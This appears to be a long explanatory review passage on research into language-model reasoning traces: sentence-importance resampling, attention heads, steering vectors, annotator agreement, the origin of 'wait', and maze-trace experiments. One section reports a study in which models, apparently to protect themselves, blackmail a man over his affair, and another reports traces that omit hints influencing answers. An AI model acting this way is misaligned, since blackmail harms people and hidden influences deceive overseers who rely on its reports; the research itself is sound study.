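A more precise experiment changes a single sentence and leaves everything before it unchanged. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) does this with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. It uses one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences per trace, with the sentences sorted into eight categories by GPT-4o.

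| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | "I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm." |
| Plan generation | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." |
| Fact retrieval | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
| Active computation | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | "There's a discrepancy here." |
| Result consolidation | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self checking | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
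| Final answer emission | "Therefore, the answer is..." |

The procedure for measuring the importance of a sentence S has four steps.

1. Cut the trace just before S and have the model continue from there 100 times, writing its own next sentence each time.
2. Cut the trace just after S and have the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the continuations without S, keep only those whose new first sentence differs from S in meaning. The test is a cosine similarity below 0.8 between vectors that represent the two sentences.
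4. Compare the final answers in the remaining continuations with the answers in those that include S.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same proportions:

importance(S) = Σ p(a) · ln [ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations without S that end in answer *a*, q(a) is the share with S, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose the model gives only the answers 19 and 20, in these invented numbers:

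| Continuations | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with S | 90 | 10 |
| 60 without S, different meaning | 24 | 36 |
| 40 without S, similar meaning | 36 | 4 |

Only the first two rows count. Without S, 40% of the answers are 19 and 60% are 20, so the importance is

0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.1) = −0.324 + 1.075 ≈ 0.75

Including the last row would make the shares 60% and 40% and reduce the importance to about 0.31. In those 40 cases the model largely paraphrased S, so they provide little evidence of what happens without it. The measure also doesn't account for whether the change improves the answer, so S would be just as important if 19 were wrong.

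### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences coded as plan generation or uncertainty management influenced the answer more than those coded as fact retrieval or active computation. They repeated the test on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found the same pattern. Self-checking sentences, which tend to come later in the trace, had little influence. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that late checks rarely change an answer.

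One problem is to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the correct answer is 19. After expressing some doubt about this method, the model suggests calculating the number's value in decimal. That suggestion had the greatest importance of any sentence in the trace. In five alternatives that the researchers print, the model reached the right answer only in the two where it set out to convert the number to decimal.

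Bogdan and colleagues also tried a simpler test, which interrupts the trace after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. By this test, active computation was the most important category. But the test missed the importance of the suggestion to convert to decimal, because the model still had to do the conversion before the suggestion could help. The answer depends on the calculations, but the model usually does them once it has chosen that method.

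Which category gets credit for this depends on the scheme. GPT-4o labelled the suggestion as plan generation. Under ThinkARM's codebook it would probably count as Explore, because it begins with "Alternatively, maybe I can". In ThinkARM's regression, a larger share of Explore was associated with wrong answers. A category can have that association on average even if some of its sentences lead the model to a right answer.

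A sentence can also strongly affect the rest of the trace without improving the answer. In another problem, the model has to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It calculates 187 − 98 = 89 and remarks that this seems a large difference. A comparison of how often later sentences appeared with and without this remark found that it raised the probability of several rechecks by 25 to 32 percentage points. But the trace ends in a wrong answer, because the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49. The correct difference is 90. One later sentence proposes rechecking the hundreds place, which the model had counted correctly.

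Resampling supports the claim that replacing this sentence changes the model's answer, but the sentence's label, "plan generation", does not explain why. The decimal suggestion may matter because it commits the model to a method, because it interrupts a faulty argument, or because of particular words in it, and the label fits all three explanations.

A low score is also hard to interpret. If the model skips a necessary calculation at first but does it a few sentences later, the answer stays the same and the original sentence seems unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations begin with a different idea. They also chose problems on which the model often gives different answers. On problems it nearly always solves, few sentences could make much difference.

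Chen and colleagues ran a related test on ten questions. They replaced a step with an incompatible one, regenerated the rest of the trace, and scored how necessary the steps were for the correct answer. The average score was 0.41 for the original traces and 0.88 after they removed low-scoring steps. Some of this increase is automatic, since removing low scores raises an average. Still, the original scores suggest that many steps in these traces were unnecessary.

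### Whether attention gives the same result

Resampling requires a lot of computation, so Bogdan and colleagues looked inside the model for evidence of which sentences matter. When a language model computes a new token, its attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers found some heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences and called them receiver heads. These heads attended most to sentences coded as plan generation, uncertainty management and self checking.

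The attention results agree with resampling on plans and doubts but not on self checking, which received a lot of attention and had little effect on the answer. A model may draw on a check while writing later sentences without changing its conclusion. The scores for individual sentences also matched only loosely, as the rank correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences under resampling averaged 0.22, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

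Another test blocked all attention to one sentence, much like the masking test of ReasoningFlow's links. Its results correlated with those from resampling at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlations were positive in nearly every trace, so the agreement is probably real, but it is too weak for one method to replace the other. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

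To test whether receiver heads matter for solving problems, the researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the strongest receiver heads, and to 37% when they chose mostly other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the two accuracies differed by only about four points. Receiver heads therefore seem to contribute somewhat more than other heads, but the test does not show that they do so by attending to important sentences.

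### Turning a behaviour up or down

Before their work on hybrid models, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether they could control particular behaviours in models distilled from R1 (*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, 2025). They used six labels: initialization, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, estimating uncertainty and backtracking. They did not steer initialization or deduction, because ordinary models devote a similar share of their responses to each as the distilled models do.

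The researchers generated traces for 500 tasks and had GPT-4o mark the passages that showed each behaviour. For each behaviour *c*, they calculated a vector from the model's activations:

u(c) = average activation in passages with c − average activation over all the traces

The passages included the token just before the behaviour began, to capture the switch to it. The researchers scaled each vector to the size of a typical activation and estimated the layer at which adding it would most affect the next token. They excluded early layers where the vector closely resembled the representations of particular words, since it might then reflect only the wording. They mostly chose middle layers.

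Adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or testing examples made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B show more of that behaviour on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them show less. This is stronger evidence for the labels than a difference in frequency alone, because the passages that GPT-4o grouped together share something in the models' activations that can produce more text with the same label.

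This experiment measured how often the behaviour occurred, not how accurate the answers were, so it cannot show whether extra backtracking helps. A model might write "Wait" and start a new approach because it has found a problem, or because the vector makes that kind of text more likely, and GPT-4o could give both the same label. The later experiment with hybrids did measure accuracy, but it steered base models towards a reasoning model's text and did not isolate the effect of backtracking.

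### Teaching behaviours before reinforcement learning

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues studied how behaviours affect what a model can learn. They trained two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 4, 5 and 9 can reach 29 with 9 × 4 − 5 − 2. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

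Before this training, Qwen sometimes checked results and abandoned failed attempts, while Llama rarely did either. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions showing the four behaviours from the comparison with LOT, including verification and backtracking. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of similar length did not produce this improvement, so longer outputs alone do not explain it.

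They also fine-tuned Llama on solutions that contained the behaviours but ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well as it did when fine-tuned on correct solutions. The examples thus gave Llama ways of searching and checking, and did not need to teach it how to solve particular puzzles. Reinforcement learning could then reward the attempts in which searching and checking led to a right answer.

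The researchers chose which behaviours to add, so this is good evidence that those behaviours can cause better learning. The evidence is strongest for tasks like Countdown, where a model can try many combinations and check each one with simple arithmetic. It concerns training as a whole, not any particular step in a finished trace. A habit of checking could help a model find better solutions during training but change few of its answers afterward, as with many of R1's late checks.

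## Whether the schemes hold across coders, models and tasks

An experiment comparing the effects of plans and checks is informative only if other coders would label the same sentences as plans and checks. The results also need to hold for models that did not learn from R1, and for tasks other than the mathematics and science problems that most researchers have used.

### Agreement between coders

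ThinkARM's automatic annotator, GPT-5, agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.83. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower agreement between two people. The study gave several models 200 short problems that ask whether a conclusion follows from one or more premises. In some, textbook logic conflicts with everyday judgment. For example, in the standard logic of obligation, a duty to tell the truth implies a duty to tell the truth or lie, which sounds wrong to most people.

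On problems where logic accepts a conclusion that everyday judgment rejects, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B gave the everyday answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the ordinary version when told to reason step by step. Two coders independently labeled 34 responses from each version by how they reached their answers. They labeled a response Formal if it relied on logical structure, Everyday if it relied on intuitive interpretation, Mixed if it did both, and Undetermined if it expressed uncertainty. The coders' agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.29 for the reasoning version and 0.15 for the ordinary one.

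The coders disagreed mostly over Formal and Mixed. They had also recorded whether each response contained explicit logical language, explicit appeals to everyday interpretation, and explicit uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues rebuilt the labels from these yes-or-no judgments by rule, so that a response with both logical and everyday language counted as a conflict between the two. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning version but only to 0.19 for the ordinary one.

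They conclude that the coders saw the same signals in the reasoning traces but combined them differently. That can only be part of the explanation, because at a kappa of 0.48 the coders still disagreed a lot about which signals were there. The sample is also very small. If chance agreement was about 40% both times, the whole rise from 0.29 to 0.48 comes from about four traces.

Much of the difference from ThinkARM probably comes from coding whole traces rather than single sentences. Suppose a trace has 30 sentences of formal logic and one remark about what people normally mean. Two coders could agree on the function of all 31 sentences but still disagree on whether the trace is Formal or Mixed. ThinkARM's coders could also look for typical phrases, while a coder choosing between Formal and Mixed has to decide how much everyday language makes a trace Mixed.

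Agreement also depends on the material, since the same two coders agreed much better on one version of Qwen3 than on the other. But responses from ordinary models are not always harder to code. In ThinkARM, GPT-5's kappa was 0.85 for ordinary models and 0.83 for reasoning models.

Most importantly, the two studies compared different kinds of coders, since ThinkARM has no figure for agreement between people. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also compared models with people, first having models label traces on programming tasks and then having two people label a sample. The table compares these figures with those from earlier studies. All are kappas except ReasoningFlow's, which is Krippendorff's alpha.

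| Study | Unit of coding | Coders compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues (Bloom's levels) | Step of any length | Two people | 0.89 |
| Lee and colleagues (ReasoningFlow) | Sentence or part of one | Two people | 0.885 |
| Li, Fan and colleagues (ThinkARM) | Sentence | GPT-5 and human labels | 0.83 |
| Yin and colleagues | Span of text | Model labels and human labels | 0.82 |
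| Li, Zhang and colleagues (first trial on R1) | Sentence | GPT-4.1 and human labels | 0.76 |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | Text between blank lines | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 0.60 |
| Ozeki and colleagues, rebuilt labels | Whole trace | Two people | 0.48 |
| Ozeki and colleagues, original labels | Whole trace | Two people | 0.29 |

People can evidently agree very well when the units are small and someone has already marked where they begin and end. The table doesn't show how much agreement depends on the unit and how much on the categories, because none of these groups coded the same traces with more than one type of unit.

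A single figure for a whole scheme also hides differences between its categories. Li, Fan and colleagues publish tables of GPT-5's errors, from which kappa can be calculated for each category against all the others. Kappa is 0.92 for Answer and 0.88 for both Read and Explore, but 0.80 for Verify, 0.78 for Analyze and 0.76 for Monitor. The labels are therefore more reliable for claims about how often models explore than for claims about how often they pause or check.

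### Four sentences under five schemes

The trace about the robe shows how much a sentence's category depends on the scheme. The schemes in the next table include the four stages of Marjanović and colleagues, ThinkARM, the categories in *Thought Anchors*, and the six labels that Venhoff and colleagues used for steering.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the fifth scheme, which has 28 elements of reasoning drawn from research in cognitive science. Some elements are general properties, such as logical coherence. Others are ways of monitoring, organizing or carrying out reasoning, such as self-awareness, causal organization and verification. GPT-4.1 looked for each element separately, so the same words can count towards several elements.

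None of these groups coded the robe trace with all five schemes. The labels below illustrate one reading of the published definitions, and other readers might label the trace differently.

| Scheme | "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems" | Half of 2 is 1 | "Wait, let me make sure" | "Half that much" could mean half of something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | Problem definition | Bloom cycle | Reconstruction cycle | Reconstruction cycle |
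| ThinkARM | Monitor | Implement | Verify | Explore |
| *Thought Anchors* | Uncertainty management | Active computation | Self checking | Uncertainty management |
| Steering labels | Estimating uncertainty | Deduction | Backtracking or estimating uncertainty | Estimating uncertainty |
| 28 elements | Self-awareness | Forward chaining | Verification | Representational restructuring |

The calculation is easy to label because every scheme has an obvious place for it. "Wait, let me make sure" is harder to label because its category in the four-stage scheme depends on where it appears. The same words would belong to the bloom cycle if R1 had written them before reaching its first answer.

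In ThinkARM, "Wait" counts as Monitor on its own but as Verify when the sentence announces a check. Automatic annotators apply this distinction differently, which helps explain why GPT-4.1 found far less verification than GPT-5. GPT-4.1 marked 64 of the human coders' Verify sentences as Monitor, while GPT-5 marked 8.

The steering labels have no category for checking. When R1 repeats a calculation and gets the same answer, a coder who labels the sentence as backtracking records a change of direction that didn't happen. One group could therefore report that R1 often backtracks and another that it often verifies, even though both coded the same sentences.

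### Models that share an ancestor

Some of the models with similar results were trained to imitate R1, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks that reasoning models in general share a structure.

| Origin | Open reasoning models in ThinkARM | Text models in *Cognitive Foundations* |
|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen team | 2 | 3 |
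| Other developers | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 16 |

R1 and its distilled versions make up four of the seven models in ThinkARM and seven of the 16 in *Cognitive Foundations*. R1 may have influenced other models in these sets too, since any developer could train a model on traces generated by R1. QwQ-32B also shares its base model with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

One way to allow for the models being related is to count each family once. The high share of Explore that distinguishes traces from direct answers in ThinkARM appears in three families: R1 and its distilled versions, the two Qwen models, and Phi-4-Reasoning, which had a different teacher. The difference is therefore not limited to R1's family, though the evidence comes from three families rather than seven separate models.

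Yin and colleagues analysed traces from R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from R1-0528. They treat agreement between the two as consistency within one lineage, not as confirmation from an independent model.

They had used patterns in the traces to recognize which task a model was working on, to write better prompts, and to stop unproductive reasoning early. They then tested these uses on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1, and report that all three carried over. Only GLM-5.1 comes from a different family, and it was also one of three models that had judged which of the original traces were valid, so its judgments may have influenced the patterns.

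### Similar rankings and recognizable models

Li, Kargupta and colleagues ranked the 28 elements by how often each model used them and found almost the same order for every model, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This similarity seems hard to reconcile with LOT, whose annotator found enough differences between two models to tell which one had written a given trace.

Both results can be true because a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. Suppose model A checks its work in 60% of its traces and backtracks in 30%, while model B does so in 30% and 15%. Both models check more often than they backtrack, so their rankings are identical. But someone who guesses A whenever a trace contains a check, and B otherwise, will be right for 60% of A's traces and 70% of B's. Given equal numbers of traces from each, that is 65% overall from a single behaviour, and LOT combines many.

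Most models in *Cognitive Foundations* used at least 25 of the 28 elements more than a minimal amount, but R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B used 16, and DeepHermes-3, the least accurate model, used only 8.

The high correlation may also be due more to the elements than to the models. Logical coherence and sequential organization are near the top of every ranking, and almost any text that works through a problem is likely to contain them. Li, Kargupta and colleagues also recorded people thinking aloud on 30 problems and had 15 of the models solve the same ones. Ranking the elements by their published average scores gives a correlation of about 0.84 between people and models. This is only roughly comparable with 0.92 because the problems are different and the measure is slightly different. Still, if the ranking is similar for people who never saw R1's traces, it is weak evidence that the models share a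 distinctive way of reasoning.

### Programming tasks

Yin and colleagues collected 3,376 traces from four kinds of programming task and divided them into spans, each showing one of eight actions. The table's last column gives the closest ThinkARM category.

| Action | What the model does | Closest in ThinkARM |
|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | Clarifies the requirements | Read or Analyze |
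| Solution design | Chooses an overall approach | Plan |
| Implementation planning | Works out the detailed steps | Plan |
| Code construction | Writes and refines code | Implement |
| Verification and validation | Tests, debugs and validates | Verify |
| Knowledge retrieval | Recalls and applies knowledge | Analyze |
| Meta-reasoning | Reflects on its own reasoning | Monitor |
| Auxiliary | Makes supporting remarks | None |

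The general outline carries over from mathematics to code, but the code scheme has no counterpart to ThinkARM's Explore category. A tentative idea about which algorithm to use would probably be labeled solution design, as would a firm decision. A researcher using the code scheme therefore could not test whether code traces contain as much exploration as ThinkARM found in mathematics.

The researchers looked for sequences of actions that were typical of each task:

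- When writing a program, the models moved from design to implementation.
- When predicting a program's output, they traced how its state changed.
- When debugging, they cycled through evidence, a fix and another check.
- When translating code, they matched the meaning of the original to the new language.

Some of these differences follow directly from the tasks, since a model can hardly fix a bug without looking for evidence of it. The sequences can also have gaps, so a trace counts as containing "problem understanding, solution design, implementation planning, code construction" if the four actions occur in that order, whatever comes before, between or after them. A model that began by writing code, abandoned it and started again from the requirements would fit the pattern as well as one that worked in order from the beginning.

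Yin and colleagues also compared valid and invalid traces. A valid trace had to be consistent and move coherently towards a solution, even if the final answer was wrong. Three language models judged each trace three times, and two people decided the less certain cases. Valid traces tended to converge after checks, while in invalid ones the reasoning model repeatedly redesigned the solution, reflected or recalled knowledge without settling anything.

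Repeated redesign was more common among the invalid traces partly because of how validity was defined. A judge looking for coherent progress will tend to reject a trace that keeps redesigning its solution. The smaller, distilled model also supplied almost three quarters of the invalid traces. The judging process found 40% of its traces invalid, compared with only 15% of R1-0528's. In the pooled data, a habit of the distilled model could therefore look like a sign of bad reasoning.

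### A blackmail scenario

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, moved further from mathematics, to a test scenario in which models sometimes threaten to reveal a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models, including R1-0528, and sorted the sentences into six categories: situation assessment, urgency and time, leverage identification, plan generation, self-preservation, and action execution.

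Several of the same researchers had worked on *Thought Anchors*, but only one of its eight categories, plan generation, appears in this list under the same name. A more general scheme would not have served the study's purpose. ThinkARM would probably label "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" as Analyze, like any other confident inference, so researchers couldn't use its labels to test whether concern for survival leads to blackmail.

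Macar and colleagues found that removing self-preservation sentences from a model's reasoning hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and intervened again whenever the same idea came back. Self-preservation was the easiest kind of idea to remove, usually disappearing after one to four attempts. Removing plans had a larger effect on how often the model chose blackmail.

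Plans also stood out in the mathematics traces of *Thought Anchors*, but that study allowed the model to return to a replaced idea later. When Macar and colleagues used a similar measure on the blackmail traces, all six categories seemed about equally important. Plans stood out there only in continuations where the replaced idea never came back, so they may well matter in both settings.

### Does R1 define the problem first?

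Marjanović and colleagues found four stages in R1's traces, starting with problem definition, in which R1 restates the task and what it has to find. Li, Kargupta and colleagues report that the models they studied, which include R1 and its distilled versions, most often begin constructing a solution before representing the problem. The two findings appear to contradict each other.

The two claims rest on different ideas of what it means to start with the problem. R1 can complete the problem definition stage by repeating the question. Representing a problem, in Li, Kargupta and colleagues' sense, requires more, such as picking out the relevant facts and constraints. Schoenfeld's distinction between Read and Analyze is similar. A trace that restates the question and then immediately starts calculating would support both claims.

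The way Li, Kargupta and colleagues determine the order adds to the difference. They start with the element whose span most often begins earliest in a trace, then repeatedly add the element most often linked to the previous one until they have a typical sequence of seven. None of the 28 elements covers simply restating the question, but a span marked as sequential organization could begin with the first sentence and cover a long series of steps. An element can therefore come first because its spans are long, even if the trace opens with a restatement.

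The choice of models may also contribute. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that R1 spent an unusually large share of its steps on understanding the problem, and DeepSeek had preferred training examples that began with understanding. R1 could be an exception to a pattern found across 16 models.

The definitions seem the most important of these explanations, because they alone can produce the contradiction, even from a single trace. In the robe problem, R1 repeats the question and then calculates that half of 2 is 1. One coder would see a problem definition followed by a bloom cycle. Another could say that R1 never built a representation of the problem beyond the words it was given, although a problem this simple hardly needs one. Applying both schemes to the same R1 traces, on problems where the relevant facts take some work to identify, would show whether any disagreement remains.

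## Whether the traces show how the model thinks

Even if coders agree on every label, their agreement is only about the text. In the robe trace, R1 writes "Wait, let me make sure" and repeats its calculation. ThinkARM's codebook would probably class this as Verify, but the label doesn't show whether the model is verifying anything. There are at least three ways to read such a sentence.

Words in a trace that express doubt or announce a check could be reporting a corresponding process inside the model. Venhoff and colleagues' steering vectors support this reading, since they suggest that at least some labels correspond to patterns in a model's activations.

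The sentence could instead be part of how the model works out its answer, like the digits a person writes down during a long multiplication. The digits help whether or not they describe what goes on in the person's head, and a written result can help the model's later steps in the same way.

The word "wait" in a trace could also be a learned style. People write "wait" when they reconsider something, and models learn from people's writing. Reinforcement learning that scores only the answer can also reinforce phrases that contributed nothing to it.

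One sentence can fit more than one of these readings, but each reading leads to different expectations. A report should track errors and mention whatever influenced the answer. If the sentence is part of the working, changing it should affect the answer. If it is a style, it should come from the training data, and a model should be able to lose it without becoming less accurate.

### Where the phrases come from

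Marjanović and colleagues caution that R1's human-like patterns may come in large part from DeepSeek's choice of training examples, some of which people had corrected, so R1 may not have rediscovered human ways of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

They also doubt that R1's checks amount to monitoring in the human sense, because it keeps re-examining points it has just expressed confidence in. In one trace, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It first gets the correct answer, 720. In a later cycle, it fixes one person's seat and gets 240. Eleven cycles after that, it tries fixing seats again, gets the same 240 and still hasn't settled which answer is right. Marjanović and colleagues call this kind of repetition rumination.

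In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning applied directly to base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 trained models still used "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. Of 14 models that began as base models without the word and were then fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 used it regularly.

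Two models built on Qwen2.5-32B had similar scores but used the word "wait" at very different rates. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained only with reinforcement learning, scored 91.4% and used it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 89.5% and used it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, which would be about 7,700 times in the same amount of text.

This is strong evidence that models can do well on these problems without "wait", and that the distilled model got the word from the traces it imitated. It is weaker evidence about checking because, as Kou and colleagues acknowledge, a model can check its work without the word. They looked for substitutes such as "hmm" and "let me check" and found that none had taken its place, but a model can also repeat a calculation without using any such phrase.

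### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero's traces are harder to explain with the style reading, because DeepSeek did not fine-tune the model on curated traces. In one output during training, the model broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment" and reconsidered its solution. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning alone had led the model to re-evaluate its work.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 questions from the MATH collection to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from, using R1-Zero's prompt template. Its responses already included "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Words like "wait" often produced false positives, so the researchers counted self-reflection by combining a list of narrower phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", with GPT-4o-mini's judgment. The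 base model still sometimes reflected on its work by this measure.

Reinforcement learning therefore did not create self-reflection from nothing. It may have made self-reflection more common, since Liu and colleagues found it more often in R1-Zero than in the base model. But R1-Zero's correct responses to these questions were also about eight times as long as the base model's, averaging 4,965 characters against 621. Although DeepSeek measured its five- to sevenfold increase in reflective words on different problems, those words may have increased no faster than the length of the responses. "Wait" is probably an exception, since DeepSeek found it almost absent early in training.

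The greater length may itself owe something to the training method. DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, spreads each output's advantage over its tokens:

weight per token = A*i* / (number of tokens in output *i*)

In the earlier example with 4 right answers among 16 outputs, each wrong output had an advantage of −0.58. That is −0.00058 per token if the output has 1,000 tokens but −0.000058 if it has 10,000, so training discourages each token less when a wrong output is long. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes wrong outputs grow, and in their experiments, a version of GRPO without this bias stopped the growth. The effect is not obvious in their averages for R1-Zero, where right and wrong responses both became about eight times as long, but those averages exclude responses that reached the length limit.

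Kou and colleagues' results fit a similar account, in which training amplifies phrases that a model already uses. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of "wait" in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. But Kou and colleagues' own training recipe slightly lowered the rate from the same starting point, so the outcome depends on the recipe. They tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so R1-Zero, which is larger, could differ.

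A model can also correct itself without the style. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never adopted the "wait, wait" tone. The style does not guarantee a benefit either. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question on which the model sometimes reflected. On nearly half of the questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than responses without it. Although this comparison holds the question constant, it may understate how much reflection helps, because a model has more to reconsider when its response has gone wrong.

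Whether reflection appears to grow can depend on the annotator. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the experts' labels but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by one language model's labels, even though that model's kappa with the experts was 0.64.

### Whether "wait" follows mistakes

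Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" carries information about errors. For each problem they prepared two partial solutions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error added. The model continued both, and the researchers recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
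| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

They measured how well the word separates the two cases with a statistic from the psychology of perception:

d′ = z(rate after errors) − z(rate after correct steps)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means that the word does not help a reader detect errors. The d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29 during training.

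This is good evidence for the report reading. If "wait" were only a stylistic habit, it should follow correct and incorrect steps equally often. But its use depends on whether the preceding step is right, so the model must compute something related to correctness before writing it. The researchers tested only arithmetic errors they had inserted, and they used OLMo-3, not R1.

A reader still could not treat each "wait" as a sign that the model had detected a mistake. If 100 of 1,000 steps were wrong and the trained model behaved as in the table, "wait" would follow about 74 of the wrong steps and 229 of the 900 correct ones, so about three quarters of its appearances would come after correct steps.

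The word can also be informative without helping the model reach its answer. In their review of earlier research, Kou and colleagues cite evidence that suppressing such words reduces accuracy only slightly in models trained with reinforcement learning. They also cite a 2026 study by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues in which turning points in traces coincided with changes in the model's belief, as measured from its activations.

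### Hints that the trace leaves out

A report can be accurate in what it includes and still omit the main cause of an answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model chooses B, but changes to C when the question comes with a remark that an expert favours C. The hint has probably influenced the answer, and a faithful trace should mention it. The acknowledgment rate is

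traces that acknowledge the hint / answers that the hint influenced

Researchers at Anthropic ran such a test on R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that it acknowledged the hint in 39% of the answers the hint had influenced. *Lie to Me*, a 2026 study of open-weight models, found a rate of 74.8% for R1. The later study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the company hosting R1 may have updated the model in between. The results differ too much for either percentage to be a fixed property of R1. Even at the higher rate, R1 didn't acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the influenced answers.

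Ordinary models also omit hints. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention them significantly more often than ordinary models do. One suggested explanation is that training with rule-based rewards encourages faithful reasoning, but the study did not have technical documentation for every model.

These tests matter for coding schemes because a trace can look normal while omitting a hint that influenced the answer. The model might calculate, write "let me check", recalculate and settle on C, and a coder would correctly label the steps Implement and Verify. The labels would not show that the model would have chosen B without the hint. The omission does not prove that the calculations were a pretence, since they may have contributed to the answer along with the hint. Mentioning the hint also proves little if the model then writes that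 the calculation alone determined the answer.

### The case against calling them thoughts

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University objects to calling these tokens thoughts or reasoning. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that the tokens help models reach right answers, but say no one has shown that the tokens lead to the answer by the logic a reader sees in them.

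In their view, people look through pages of R1's output, recognize phrases they might use themselves and assume the reasoning is sound. They call the analysis by Marjanović and colleagues "qualitative and suggestible". They exempt from this criticism research into how the tokens help the model itself, and give *Thought Anchors* as an example.

They also argue that "aha" cannot mean what it means for a person, whose state of mind has just changed. When a model generates "aha", the only difference at the next step is one more token in its input. That is true, but the word can still be meaningful, because the model computes new activations at every token, and these can depend on whether an earlier step was wrong, as the test with inserted errors suggests.

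The group's main experiments use traces that a program can check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores the cell *n* with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the number of moves from the start, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the starting cell has g = 0, h = 1 + 2 = 3 and f = 3. Each entry gives a cell, its g and h values, and whether the algorithm is adding the cell to its list or has finished with it. A program replays the entries and rejects the trace if it finds an illegal one, such as a move into a wall.

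The researchers then trained other models on swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the A* steps for a different maze. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Open caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same type | 56.2% | 89.1% |
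| Random walls | Open caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes without traces solved only 10.0% of mazes of that type. Training on traces therefore helped greatly, even when the traces were unrelated to the maze. The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace for the maze they were given.

Reinforcement learning did not restore the connection between valid traces and correct solutions. After further training that rewarded correct paths, the model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces solved 89.1% of mazes of that type, up from 56.2%, but its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

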